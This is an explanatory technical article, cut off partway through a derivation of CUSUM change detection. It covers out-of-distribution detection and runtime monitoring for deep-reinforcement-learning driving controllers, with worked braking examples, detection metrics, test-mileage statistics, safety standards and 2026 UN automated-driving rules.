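# Detecting anomalous behaviour of learned driving controllers before deployment

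## Learned driving controllers and what counts as anomalous behaviour

A driving controller turns what a vehicle observes (camera images, distances, its own speed) into steering, throttle and brake commands. In a learned controller, a trained neural network does this instead of rules written by an engineer. Researchers call the function it computes a policy. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is one way to train the network. The network drives by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to maximize the total numerical reward.

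Training covers only some of the situations a car can meet on the road. In other situations the network keeps issuing commands, and the bad ones look just like the good ones. Fast and accurate detection of anomalous behaviour therefore "appears to be a prerequisite" for deep RL in safety-critical systems, as Gardille and Ahmad write in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*. But "anomalous" covers several things, and a detector that works for one can miss another entirely.

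### A car, a pedestrian and four brake settings

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP small enough to describe in full, for a car that meets a pedestrian at the roadside.

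The state is fifteen numbers that give the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car at each of the last five time steps. The Markov assumption is that the state contains everything in the past that affects the future. A single time step would break this assumption because it doesn't show whether the pedestrian is standing or walking. Every tenth of a second, the car picks one of four actions, which are full, medium and weak braking (9.8, 5.9 and 2.9 metres per second squared) and no braking. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Here it combines the physics of the car with the behaviour of the pedestrian, who steps into the road half the time during training and otherwise stays put.

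The reward must discourage the car from braking for every distant pedestrian, which would keep it from making progress, and from braking too late to avoid a collision. Chae and colleagues penalise collisions and also apply a braking penalty that grows with the square of the distance to the pedestrian. With their weights, the penalty for one time step of full braking is about 2.5 points at 50 metres and 0.2 points at 10 metres. The penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 100 points or slightly more, depending on speed.

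Training estimates a value q(s, a) for each state and action: the sum of rewards that the car can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ. There are far too many states to list, so a neural network computes q from the fifteen numbers. After a simulated step the algorithm compares the network's estimate q(s, a) with

r + γ · max q(s′, a′),

which is the reward that actually came plus the discounted value of the best next action, and it nudges the parameters to shrink the squared difference. The policy follows directly: in each state, take the action with the largest q. Collisions were so rare in the training record that learning never settled until Chae and colleagues kept a separate store of crashes and mixed ten entries from it into every update. After that the policy converged in about 2,000 episodes. In 10,000 simulated trials per setting it avoided every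 collision when the pedestrian stepped out more than 1.5 seconds ahead of the car.

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as training a policy until its performance and safety look acceptable, then freezing its parameters and deploying it. The frozen policy is a fixed calculation. The braking policy takes fifteen numbers, passes them through layers of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, and produces four values, one for each brake setting. The car applies the setting with the largest value. Since there is always a largest value, the car applies a setting even at 200 km/h or when a dead sensor reports every distance as zero. The network has no fifth output for an input that makes no sense, which is why Haider and colleagues speak of systems that fail silently.

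Most driving policies in the research literature do not predict how the car will respond to their actions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers and reports that more than 80% rely on model-free methods, which learn what to do without learning the transition function. Such a policy can rate full braking above weak braking without estimating how fast the car should be going a tenth of a second later. Any check on the car's response therefore requires a separate component.

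All the papers in that review used the same simulator, CARLA. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an open-source simulator of urban driving, built on a video-game engine, with streets, buildings, weather, pedestrians and other cars. A server program runs the physics and renders the scene. The controller runs in a client program, which sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings and a record of collisions and lane violations. Cameras were the only real sensors in 2017, but Delavari and colleagues now also list lidar, radar and satellite positioning, as well as a vehicle model that includes wheel friction and suspension. Researchers use CARLA because even one instrumented car is expensive, because nobody can stage a child running in front of a real car, and because a tester can change the conditions and repeat the trip. Two experiments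 "in CARLA" may differ in graphics and vehicles, depending on the version used. Version 0.10.0, which CARLA's list of releases dates to December 2024, has remodelled vehicles and uses Unreal Engine 5.5, while version 0.9.16 still uses Unreal Engine 4.26 (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*).

### What is unusual and what is dangerous

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the observations or transitions in the policy's training. The boundary is fairly easy to state for the braking policy, because Chae and colleagues drew the car's starting speed from 10 to 60 km/h and the pedestrian's speed from 2 to 4 metres per second. A car at 90 km/h or a sprinting pedestrian is therefore OOD. Nobody can write down the boundary for a policy that drives on camera images.

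Haider and colleagues describe several ways to draw the boundary between known and unknown. The strictest treats everything that did not occur in training as unknown, which allows firm guarantees but leaves the policy no room to generalise. Looser definitions compare a single state, a sequence of states or the whole process with training, and each needs its own measure of similarity. A detector that compares single states will miss an anomaly that lies only in their order. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) found no consensus in earlier work on what out-of-distribution (OOD) execution means in reinforcement learning.

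Researchers agree more on how to sort anomalies by the part of the MDP that changes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines a sensory anomaly as one that alters what the controller observes while the world behaves as before. Its example is dust or a smudge on a camera lens. The paper points out that such dirt distorts successive readings in the same way, whereas many earlier tests used random noise that was independent from step to step. A sensory anomaly can also remove information that the policy needs, so that the observation no longer gives the full state and the MDP becomes partially observable.

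A dynamics anomaly changes the transition function, so that the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. Nasvytis and colleagues call this a semantic anomaly, and *DEEDEE* (2025), a later paper on detection, keeps their term. For a car, the obvious example is worn tyres. At 60 km/h, full braking at 9.8 metres per second squared stops the car in about 14 metres. If bald tyres on a wet road halve that deceleration, the car needs about 28 metres to stop. The fifteen numbers may all look normal beforehand. The change becomes visible only once the car brakes, and the discrepancy is small at first. After a tenth of a second, the car is travelling at 16.2 metres per second instead of the normal 15.7.

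On the road, each kind can lead to the other. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) stress in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a policy's actions help determine its later inputs, unlike the outputs of a program that labels photographs. A smudge that hides a lane marking leads to a wrong steering command, which moves the car, and the next image comes from a place where the car never was in training.

Neither kind of anomaly is the same as harmful behaviour. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is harmful whether the cause is a dirty lens, worn tyres or a policy that never learned to brake properly. Haider and colleagues state that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and their experiment with a simulated robot arm supports this. They trained a policy to move a box to a target, froze the policy, and ran 100 episodes in the original setting and in each of five altered ones. They counted any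 drop of the box to the floor, or onto the tabletop from more than 10 centimetres, as a safety-critical event. The table lists some of their counts alongside a result from the first CARLA experiments, in which Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a driving policy by deep RL.

| | Mostly no harm | Frequent harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar situation** | Haider and colleagues: original box, no critical drop in 100 episodes | Dosovitskiy and colleagues: RL policy in its training town and training weather, one collision with a static object every 0.42 km |
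| **OOD situation** | Haider and colleagues: box starts near the table's edge, no critical drop in 88 of 100 episodes | Haider and colleagues: box slides across the table, critical drops in 68 of 100 episodes |

The top right cell is a problem for anyone who hopes that OOD detection will make a controller safe. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged none of that driving policy's crashes, because nothing about the conditions was new. The policy was bad, completing 7% of its trips through traffic in conditions it had trained in, after what its developers considered little training for deep RL. Better policies have followed since 2017, but the same argument applies to any policy that crashes in familiar conditions.

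The bottom left cell also has an example in driving. In the same CARLA experiments, a system with learned perception and a hand-written planner drove further between collisions in two kinds of weather that were not in its training data than in its training weather. The distance was 16.1 km against 10.0 km for collisions with static objects, and 20.2 km against 16.4 km for collisions with cars. An alarm triggered by all unfamiliar weather would have stopped the system unnecessarily.

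However, task completion is a poor measure of safety. When the box was twenty times heavier than the original, the robot arm still reached the target in 82 of 100 episodes, but it critically dropped the box in 30, including at least 12 of the successful ones. A third system in the CARLA study, which learned by imitating human drivers, completed almost as many trips in new weather as in familiar weather (82% against 83%), but hit another car every 1.9 km instead of every 3.3 km.

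### Two meanings of "before deployment"

Detection "before deployment" can mean two things, one of which is inspection with a detector that is used only in the laboratory. A developer with a frozen policy simulates the city where it will drive, lets the policy drive there, and has the detector mark the stretches in which observations or vehicle responses depart from training. Engineers look at those stretches, then retrain the policy or withhold it. The detector can work through whole recordings afterwards, so it makes little difference whether it flags a problem in a tenth of a second or in a minute.

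The other meaning concerns a runtime monitor, a detector that runs in the car while it drives and hands control to a fallback after an alarm. A fallback is a safe behaviour that does not depend on the policy; Nasvytis and colleagues mention parking at the side of the road. The monitor, including its threshold and fallback, must be validated before deployment, while detection itself happens on the road and must be fast.

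Haider and colleagues place OOD detection in this second role. They follow ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, in separating design-time measures from operation-time measures, and they argue that design-time measures are not enough because no one can list in advance everything a vehicle will encounter on an open road. A simulated inspection contains only the surprises that somebody programmed. Validating the monitor has the same limitation, because the developer must invent the anomalies to test it on. Haider and colleagues concede that this applies to their own experiment, since an event is no longer unknown once someone has defined it.

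### Four measures of a detector

A detector gives each moment or stretch of driving an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that it has scored ten moments, five from normal driving and five from after a tester introduced an anomaly:

- normal: 10, 20, 30, 40, 70
- anomalous: 35, 60, 80, 90, 95

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The five anomalous and five normal scores form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The anomalous score of 35 is higher than three of the normal scores, the 60 is higher than four, and the other three are higher than all five. The anomalous score is therefore higher in 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 22/25 = 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

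FPR95 is the share of normal moments that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. With only five anomalous moments, the detector must catch all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 35. The normal scores 40 and 70 then also raise alarms, and FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. If the weakest anomalous score were 5 instead of 35, AUROC would fall to 0.76 and FPR95 would rise to 100%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC even if it can catch a few anomalies only by raising alarms constantly.

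Both figures depend on what the tester labels as anomalous, which is usually every moment after the disturbance began, whether or not it caused harm. A high AUROC therefore shows that a detector separates the two rows of the table above, but does not show whether it separates the columns. FPR95 also requires anomalous examples to set the threshold. Haider and colleagues treat OOD events as unknown in advance, and instead use undisturbed episodes, their task's equivalent of normal driving data, to set a threshold that leaves 99% of normal moments unflagged.

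The remaining two measures are times. Detection delay is the time from the start of the anomaly to the first alarm. Danesh and Fern (2021) already reported it alongside AUROC and the false alarm rate in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. The average delay needs some care because Mittag and colleagues record the end of the episode as the detection time when a detector never raises an alarm, so a complete miss counts as a long but finite delay.

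Haider and colleagues compute buffer time as the time of the harmful event minus the time of the first alarm. For example, mud covers a camera at 2.0 seconds, the alarm comes at 2.6, and the car, holding 60 km/h, would hit a pedestrian at 4.0. The detection delay is 0.6 seconds and the buffer time is 1.4 seconds, during which the car would cover about 23 metres. If the fallback reacts instantly, full braking stops the car in time on good tyres, which need 14 metres, but not on bald tyres, which need 28.

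## Why detection is called a prerequisite

Gardille and Ahmad claim three times in two pages that detection is a prerequisite, but they word the claim differently each time. In the abstract, the thing to detect is anomalous behaviour. In the introduction, it is a change in how the environment responds to the policy's actions. In the conclusion, they make their strongest claim, that monitoring is "necessary to ensure safety". In support, they mention early CARLA experiments in which a small change to the engine, or a change in the weather, led a trained policy to make harmful decisions. These experiments are evidence that a policy can fail when conditions change, but they don't show that detection is the only remedy, and Gardille and Ahmad offer no argument that rules out the others.

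The safety literature does contain the parts of such an argument. Put together, they look like this:

1. Open roads bring conditions that were absent from training.
2. In some of those conditions the policy acts dangerously, and nothing in its output reveals this.
3. Testing before deployment cannot find all of those conditions.
4. Therefore something must notice them while the car drives, and hand control to a fallback.

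The first premise is hard to dispute for a car on public roads. A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which works through a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between hubs, treats departures from the ODD as inevitable in an open environment. The premise is much weaker for a shuttle on a fenced track, where the operator decides what gets onto the road.

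The second premise follows from how a policy computes its actions, since the braking policy outputs a brake setting even when its input makes no sense. The third premise needs a longer argument, because a developer might hope to drive far enough during testing to discover everything important.

### What test miles can prove

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND, an American research organisation, how far a fleet would have to drive. They started from the human record. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a driverless fleet has exactly this rate. Its chance of covering n miles without a death is

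(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ,

and at 275 million miles this chance has fallen to 5%. A fleet that really does get that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the human one. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND report, gives the same 275 million and names the binomial distribution as the basis. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer: divide 3 by the rate. A hundred cars that drive day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. A single death on the way would push the requirement to about 435 million miles.

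In a statement printed by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. The formula supports her claim for deaths, because 10 million miles without a death would only show that the rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, roughly 27 times the human rate. It does not support her claim for injuries. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below the human one.

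Proving that a fleet is better than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) collects three estimates: 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye). According to the paper, all three models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure avoids this problem because it comes from a binomial model.

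These calculations all concern a rate, whereas the third premise is about finding dangerous conditions. They are still relevant to that premise because rare conditions are unlikely to appear in testing. A condition that occurs once in 100 million miles has less than a one in ten chance of appearing during 10 million test miles. If the policy crashes every time it meets that condition, the developer will probably not find out until a customer's car crashes.

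Safety engineers still argue over how much the RAND calculation proves. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a system safety mailing list, one contributor objects that it considers only a car's mileage. The contributor argues that nobody would build such a vehicle without abundant precautions, so road miles should add to the confidence that a developer already has. Including that prior confidence is reasonable and can reduce the number of miles needed, but it makes the result depend on the earlier evidence. For a policy trained in simulation, that evidence comes largely from situations that somebody programmed. Such calculations also assume, as the contributor points out, that everything stays the same throughout, so strictly the mileage count restarts at zero when the policy is retrained.

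Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that safety depends on "risk hot-spots" as well as average failure rates. For example, a fleet could match human drivers on average and still fail every time it meets an overturned lorry.

### Choosing scenarios instead of counting miles

Developers can drive fewer test miles by testing the situations that worry them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps into the road". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a speed of 10 to 60 km/h for the car and 2 to 4 metres per second for the pedestrian. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and only this kind can run in a simulator.

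Ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion concrete scenarios, and according to the paper, producing a comprehensive set of edge cases by hand is infeasible. A computer can sample scenarios automatically, but only from the ranges someone has written down. If the list has no entry for mud on the lens, every simulated trip will have a clean lens, however many are run.

*CUBICS* (2026) describes this research in similar terms. Researchers regard mileage alone as infeasible and organise their evidence around scenarios, environmental conditions and how often a car meets each, but many of their methods still struggle with rare and unknown scenarios. *CUBICS* proposes dividing the ODD into situations, attaching a statistical guarantee to each, and continually revising both the guarantees and the estimated frequency of each situation. This is a sensible way to learn from operation,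 but proposing it concedes the third premise, because a complete list of situations would need no revision.

### What the standards ask for

The older safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers hardware failures and systematic design mistakes. It does not cover a policy that brakes too late while every part works as designed. Haider and colleagues explain that its methods also transfer badly to neural networks. A test suite can execute every line of a network's code and reveal little, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned parameters.

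ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers this gap. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models, maps its results onto five of the standard's clauses. Under these, a developer specifies the function and its ODD, rates the severity of possible harm, sets a criterion for acceptable residual risk, identifies triggering conditions (circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour), and argues for release. The most relevant clause here is Clause 11, which, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, requires developers to validate the space of unknown scenarios, for instance with simulation and randomised scenarios.

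SOTIF also calls for assurance to continue after release, which a runtime monitor can support. But Haider and colleagues find the standard abstract, with only vague guidance on how to uncover unknown hazards or what an acceptance criterion for a machine-learning method should look like. ISO/PAS 8800 applies SOTIF's principles to machine learning in vehicles and, like SOTIF, requires developers to specify edge cases. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a documented safety case and on indicators that developers track in operation to learn when an assumption in the case was wrong.

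### The United Nations rules in late 2026

Regulators have taken a similar approach. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) describes two instruments with a shared technical foundation. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides what to adopt.

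The binding regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. A notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected January. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the binding regulation.

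Under both instruments, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human and have a safe fallback. According to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft template contained no numerical performance limits and did not mandate any specific technology. A manufacturer can therefore comply without an OOD detector if its safety case persuades the authority by other means.

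The rules include two duties that resemble OOD detection but differ from it. One is monitoring after deployment, in which the manufacturer collects and reports safety-relevant events. This can make other cars safer, but it comes too late to prevent the accidents being reported. The other is recognising the limits of the ODD. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes an automated driving system under European law as one that recognises these limits and its own technical malfunctions. But an ODD is a written list of conditions. A car with worn tyres on a dry motorway at noon can satisfy all of them and still respond to braking in a way that never occurred in the policy's training.

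Regulators have not settled how to treat learned controllers. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a Japanese paper of October 2026 on systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. The paper raises concerns about their black-box nature and proposes that the working group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements. A British paper from September lists open questions about what should happen after a car leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

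The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If a system relies on a human to take over and the human fails to do so, the standard requires the car to perform a "minimum risk maneuver", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United States has no federal rule in force, and its road-safety agency is accepting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027.

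### From a detector to a safety argument

If regulators read a safety case, the developer has to explain what the detector contributes to it. Haider and colleagues propose five steps. The table applies them to the car that brakes for a pedestrian. The examples in the middle column are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

| Step | For the braking car | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
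| Define the ODD | Dry street, one pedestrian, car at 10 to 60 km/h | Do we understand the context? |
| Explore potential unknowns | A sensor may report false distances; the brakes may slow the car less than usual | Do we understand the context? |
| Specify the detector | Compare the speed a model predicts after each braking step with the measured speed | Is there convincing evidence that it finds such unknowns? |
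| Select the threshold | Choose how large a discrepancy raises the alarm | Do alarm and fallback together reduce failures? |
| Choose the fallback | Brake fully and stop | Do alarm and fallback together reduce failures? |

For the second step, Haider and colleagues ask in what ways a surprise could show itself in this task, which is more modest than listing surprises nobody has thought of. The answer limits every later step. The detector in the table compares speeds, so it can detect weak brakes. But if a sensor reports the pedestrian 20 metres too far away, the car still slows exactly as the model predicts and the detector raises no alarm, so evidence that it works for brakes doesn't show that it works for sensors.

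The right-hand column is part of what Haider and colleagues, following Hawkins and colleagues (2011), call a confidence argument. The safety argument is that the car is safe because a detector intercepts dangerous unknowns. The confidence argument consists of reasons to believe that the context, evidence and logic of that claim are sound.

The last row is easy to neglect. Haider and colleagues call OOD detection useless without a fallback that can keep the system safe. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that raised the alarm. If the brakes are faulty, for example, full braking is a poor fallback unless the alarm leaves enough distance to stop. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* similarly divides its truck example into claims that the truck reads its operating conditions correctly, that it classifies a departure from the ODD correctly, and that this classification triggers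 the manoeuvre to a safe state.

Haider and colleagues cite an architecture by Biondi and colleagues (2019) in which a monitor switches control between the learned component and a safe fallback. Its designers claim a practical advantage, which is that only the recovery system needs to be certified, not the learned component. They left the design of the monitor, which is the hard part, to future work.

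### Training for everything

A developer might prefer to train the policy so broadly that little remains unfamiliar. The simulator can vary friction, weather and light at random. It can also use self-play, in which many copies of a policy drive among one another and encounter behaviour that no engineer scripted.

Haider and colleagues distinguish three causes of unfamiliar situations, and broad training helps with two of them. The policy may have explored too little of its training environment, or it may have explored enough but learned badly. A developer can discover both problems in the simulator. The third cause is a change in the world that the training did not include, and more of the same training does not help with it. For example, self-play exposes the policy to new kinds of traffic, but not to worn tyres unless someone has programmed tyre wear into the simulator.

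Broad training could still make the remaining risk small enough to accept, but it is hard to show that it has, which leads back to the third premise. Published results offer limited help. Haider and colleagues observe that research on safe reinforcement learning evaluates policies almost exclusively in the environment they were trained in.

Another possibility is to adapt the controller during operation. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a system that generates new controllers, with formal guarantees, when conditions drift out of the ODD. These controllers replace the fallback, but the system still includes a detector. Its adaptation loop begins with a runtime check that detects safety violations rather than novelty.

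### Rules around the policy

A safety envelope is a layer of hand-written rules that overrides any action that would take the car out of a safe region. For the braking car, one rule could be enough: brake fully once the distance to a pedestrian in the road falls to the stopping distance plus a margin. The rule applies whether the policy failed because of a strange input or because it never learned to brake. This is an advantage over an OOD detector, which reacts only to unfamiliar inputs.

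But the stopping distance assumes how well the car brakes. If the rule begins to brake at 14 metres, the distance for good tyres at 60 km/h, a car whose bald tyres halve the deceleration hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. An engineer who foresees this can write 28 metres into the rule, and the envelope then protects the pedestrian without detecting anything, but the car also brakes earlier for every pedestrian on every dry day. On ice, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the rule would need 139 metres, and no one would use a car that stopped for people so far away. The engineer has to stop adding caution at some point, and in conditions worse than the rule allows for, the envelope fails without warning, just as the policy does.

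The rule also depends on a measurement of the distance to the pedestrian. If that measurement comes from the same camera that caused the policy's error, the rule will also apply the brakes late. A separate radar would help. Haider and colleagues write that research on such protective layers assumes a closed world, in which nothing changes after training, and that strong guarantees have so far worked only in problems with few dimensions.

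For this reason, envelopes and detectors work well together. A detector that detects weak braking could switch the rule from 14 metres to 28, so that the more cautious rule applies only when the car needs it.

### Alarms about nothing

Critics of novelty detection can also point out that most new things, such as unfamiliar billboards or car colours, are harmless. Haider and colleagues themselves call OOD detection overly sensitive and prone to false positives.

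This doesn't refute the argument, which assumes only that some novel situations are dangerous and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. Haider and colleagues write that a car may slow down in an unknown situation but should never crash. This reply works as long as the fallback is mild. Easing off the accelerator for a strange billboard delays the car by a few seconds, but an emergency stop on a motorway can cause the accident that the alarm was meant to prevent.

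*When and How Severely* suggests grading the response by the severity of the consequences. Scenes with stop signals and scenes with passing manoeuvres had the same threshold for unacceptable error, but errors beyond it had severe consequences in the stop-signal scenes and mild ones in the passing scenes. The paper concludes that the two call for different responses. A detector that only measures how unfamiliar a scene looks cannot make this distinction unless somebody adds knowledge of what can go wrong.

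### How strong the claim can be

Some safe designs could do without novelty detection, so it is not a prerequisite in the strict sense. A slow shuttle on a closed track could rely on a worst-case envelope instead, as could any vehicle whose passengers tolerate very cautious driving. The premises support a broader requirement that, on open roads, something other than the policy must check what is happening while the car drives. An envelope meets that requirement as long as its assumptions hold.

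Engineers can't design a car to drive at ordinary speeds on public roads while always assuming the worst about its tyres, brakes and sensors, so they need a way to detect when their normal assumptions no longer hold. For a learned controller driving under these conditions, Gardille and Ahmad's claim that detection is a prerequisite is a reasonable engineering judgement, provided the alarm comes early enough to act on and isn't so frequent that it gets ignored.

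## How early and how accurate an alarm has to be

How early an alarm has to come depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance to anything it might hit. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. Suppose the fallback brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. The car then stops in about 2 seconds (13.9 / 7) and 14 metres (13.9² / 14), and every tenth of a second before the brakes come on adds 1.4 metres.

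Those 1.4 metres matter because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. A car that starts braking 0.1 seconds too late to stop for a pedestrian hits them at 16 km/h, and one that starts 0.5 seconds too late hits them at 35 km/h.

### Counting back from the collision

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road 40 metres ahead when a distance sensor begins to give false readings, and the policy does not brake. The car would reach the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds. It needs 14 metres to stop, so the brakes must come on within 1.9 seconds. If switching to the fallback takes 0.2 seconds, the detector has 1.7 seconds to raise an alarm, or 17 decisions for a controller that acts ten times a second.

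Few tasks allow such a simple calculation, but the deadline can be found by trial in a simulator. Haider and colleagues replayed each robot-arm episode that ended in a critical drop, with the same starting conditions. They switched to the fallback (the arm stops moving) one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on until the drop no longer happened. When the box was sliding across the table, the fallback could have prevented only 27 of the 68 critical drops, however early the switch. No detector could have prevented the other 41 without a better fallback.

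### What false alarms cost

A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, Haider and colleagues' threshold, which flags 1% of normal moments, would produce 360 false alarms an hour in a car, or one every ten seconds.

If a developer will accept one false alarm in 100 hours, a detector that checks ten decisions per second may raise only one in 3.6 million decisions. This conversion assumes that the steps are independent, but false alarms come in clusters because the road looks much the same a tenth of a second later. The 360 alarms might amount to 40 interruptions of about a second each, which is still far too many.

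Setting a threshold this strict takes a lot of driving. One detector tested by Mittag and colleagues raises an alarm only when its score exceeds the highest score in a set of normal data kept aside to set the threshold. If the moments are independent, a new normal moment scores higher than all N earlier ones with a probability of 1/(N + 1), so a rate of 3 in 10 million takes about 100 hours of recordings. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on 30 simulated episodes of at most 500 steps, which would be 25 minutes of driving at ten steps a second. To be 95% confident of the rate, the developer needs 300 hours of normal driving without an alarm, by the shortcut used for test miles (divide 3 by the rate).

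One false alarm in 100 hours may be tolerable for someone who drives an hour a day, but less so for a large fleet. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. At that rate of false alarms, three million robotaxis each driving ten hours a day would make 300,000 needless stops daily.

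A needless stop can also injure people. Suppose the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared for no reason while another car follows one second behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. If the fallback instead slows the first car at 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind can stop in time by braking at 2.5. But the gentler stop takes 48 metres instead of 14, so the alarm has to come 2.5 seconds earlier. If the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead when the sensor fails, even an immediate alarm would come too late for the gentler stop.

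False alarms are a bigger problem when dangerous anomalies are rare. If a dangerous anomaly occurs once in 1,000 hours, a detector that catches every one but also raises one false alarm per 100 hours will be wrong in ten of every eleven alarms. A remote operator who has to respond to these alarms will soon expect each one to be false.

### Why a faster alarm means more false ones

The detector described earlier compares predicted with measured speed during braking, and engineers call the difference the residual. With good brakes, the car loses 0.7 metres per second in each 0.1-second step of hard braking. A fault that halves the braking force cuts that loss to 0.35, which shifts the residual by 0.35 metres per second. If sensor noise and bumps already give the residual a standard deviation of 0.35 metres per second, the fault shifts it by one standard deviation. A single reading is then weak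 evidence of a fault, because a car with good brakes produces a residual at least that large in about 16% of steps.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when one reading passes a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls this a Shewhart chart, after a method from industrial quality control. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10 million requires a threshold of five standard deviations. After the fault begins, a reading passes that threshold about once in 32,000 steps, or once every 53 minutes of braking.

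The detector wastes evidence by judging each reading alone. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds the evidence up. It requires two probability distributions for the residual x, f₀ for normal operation and f₁ for operation after the fault. For each reading it computes the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

which is positive when the reading fits the fault better and negative when it fits normal operation better. The running total W starts at zero and follows the rule

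Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. W never falls below zero, so a long stretch of normal driving does not build up a negative total that would delay the next alarm.

The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives ℓ for normally distributed readings. If x is measured in standard deviations and the fault shifts its mean by μ, then ℓ(x) = μ(x − μ/2). For a shift of one standard deviation, the detector subtracts 0.5 from each reading. Readings of −0.6, 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 contribute −1.1, −0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.6, so W takes the values 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9.

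How fast W climbs after the fault depends on the average of ℓ under f₁. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) dx.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, it is μ²/2.

A higher threshold b makes false alarms rarer, but W then takes longer to reach it. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the mean number of steps between false alarms grows in proportion to eᵇ, while the delay is roughly b/D. Combining the two gives

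delay ≈ ln(mean steps between false alarms) / D.

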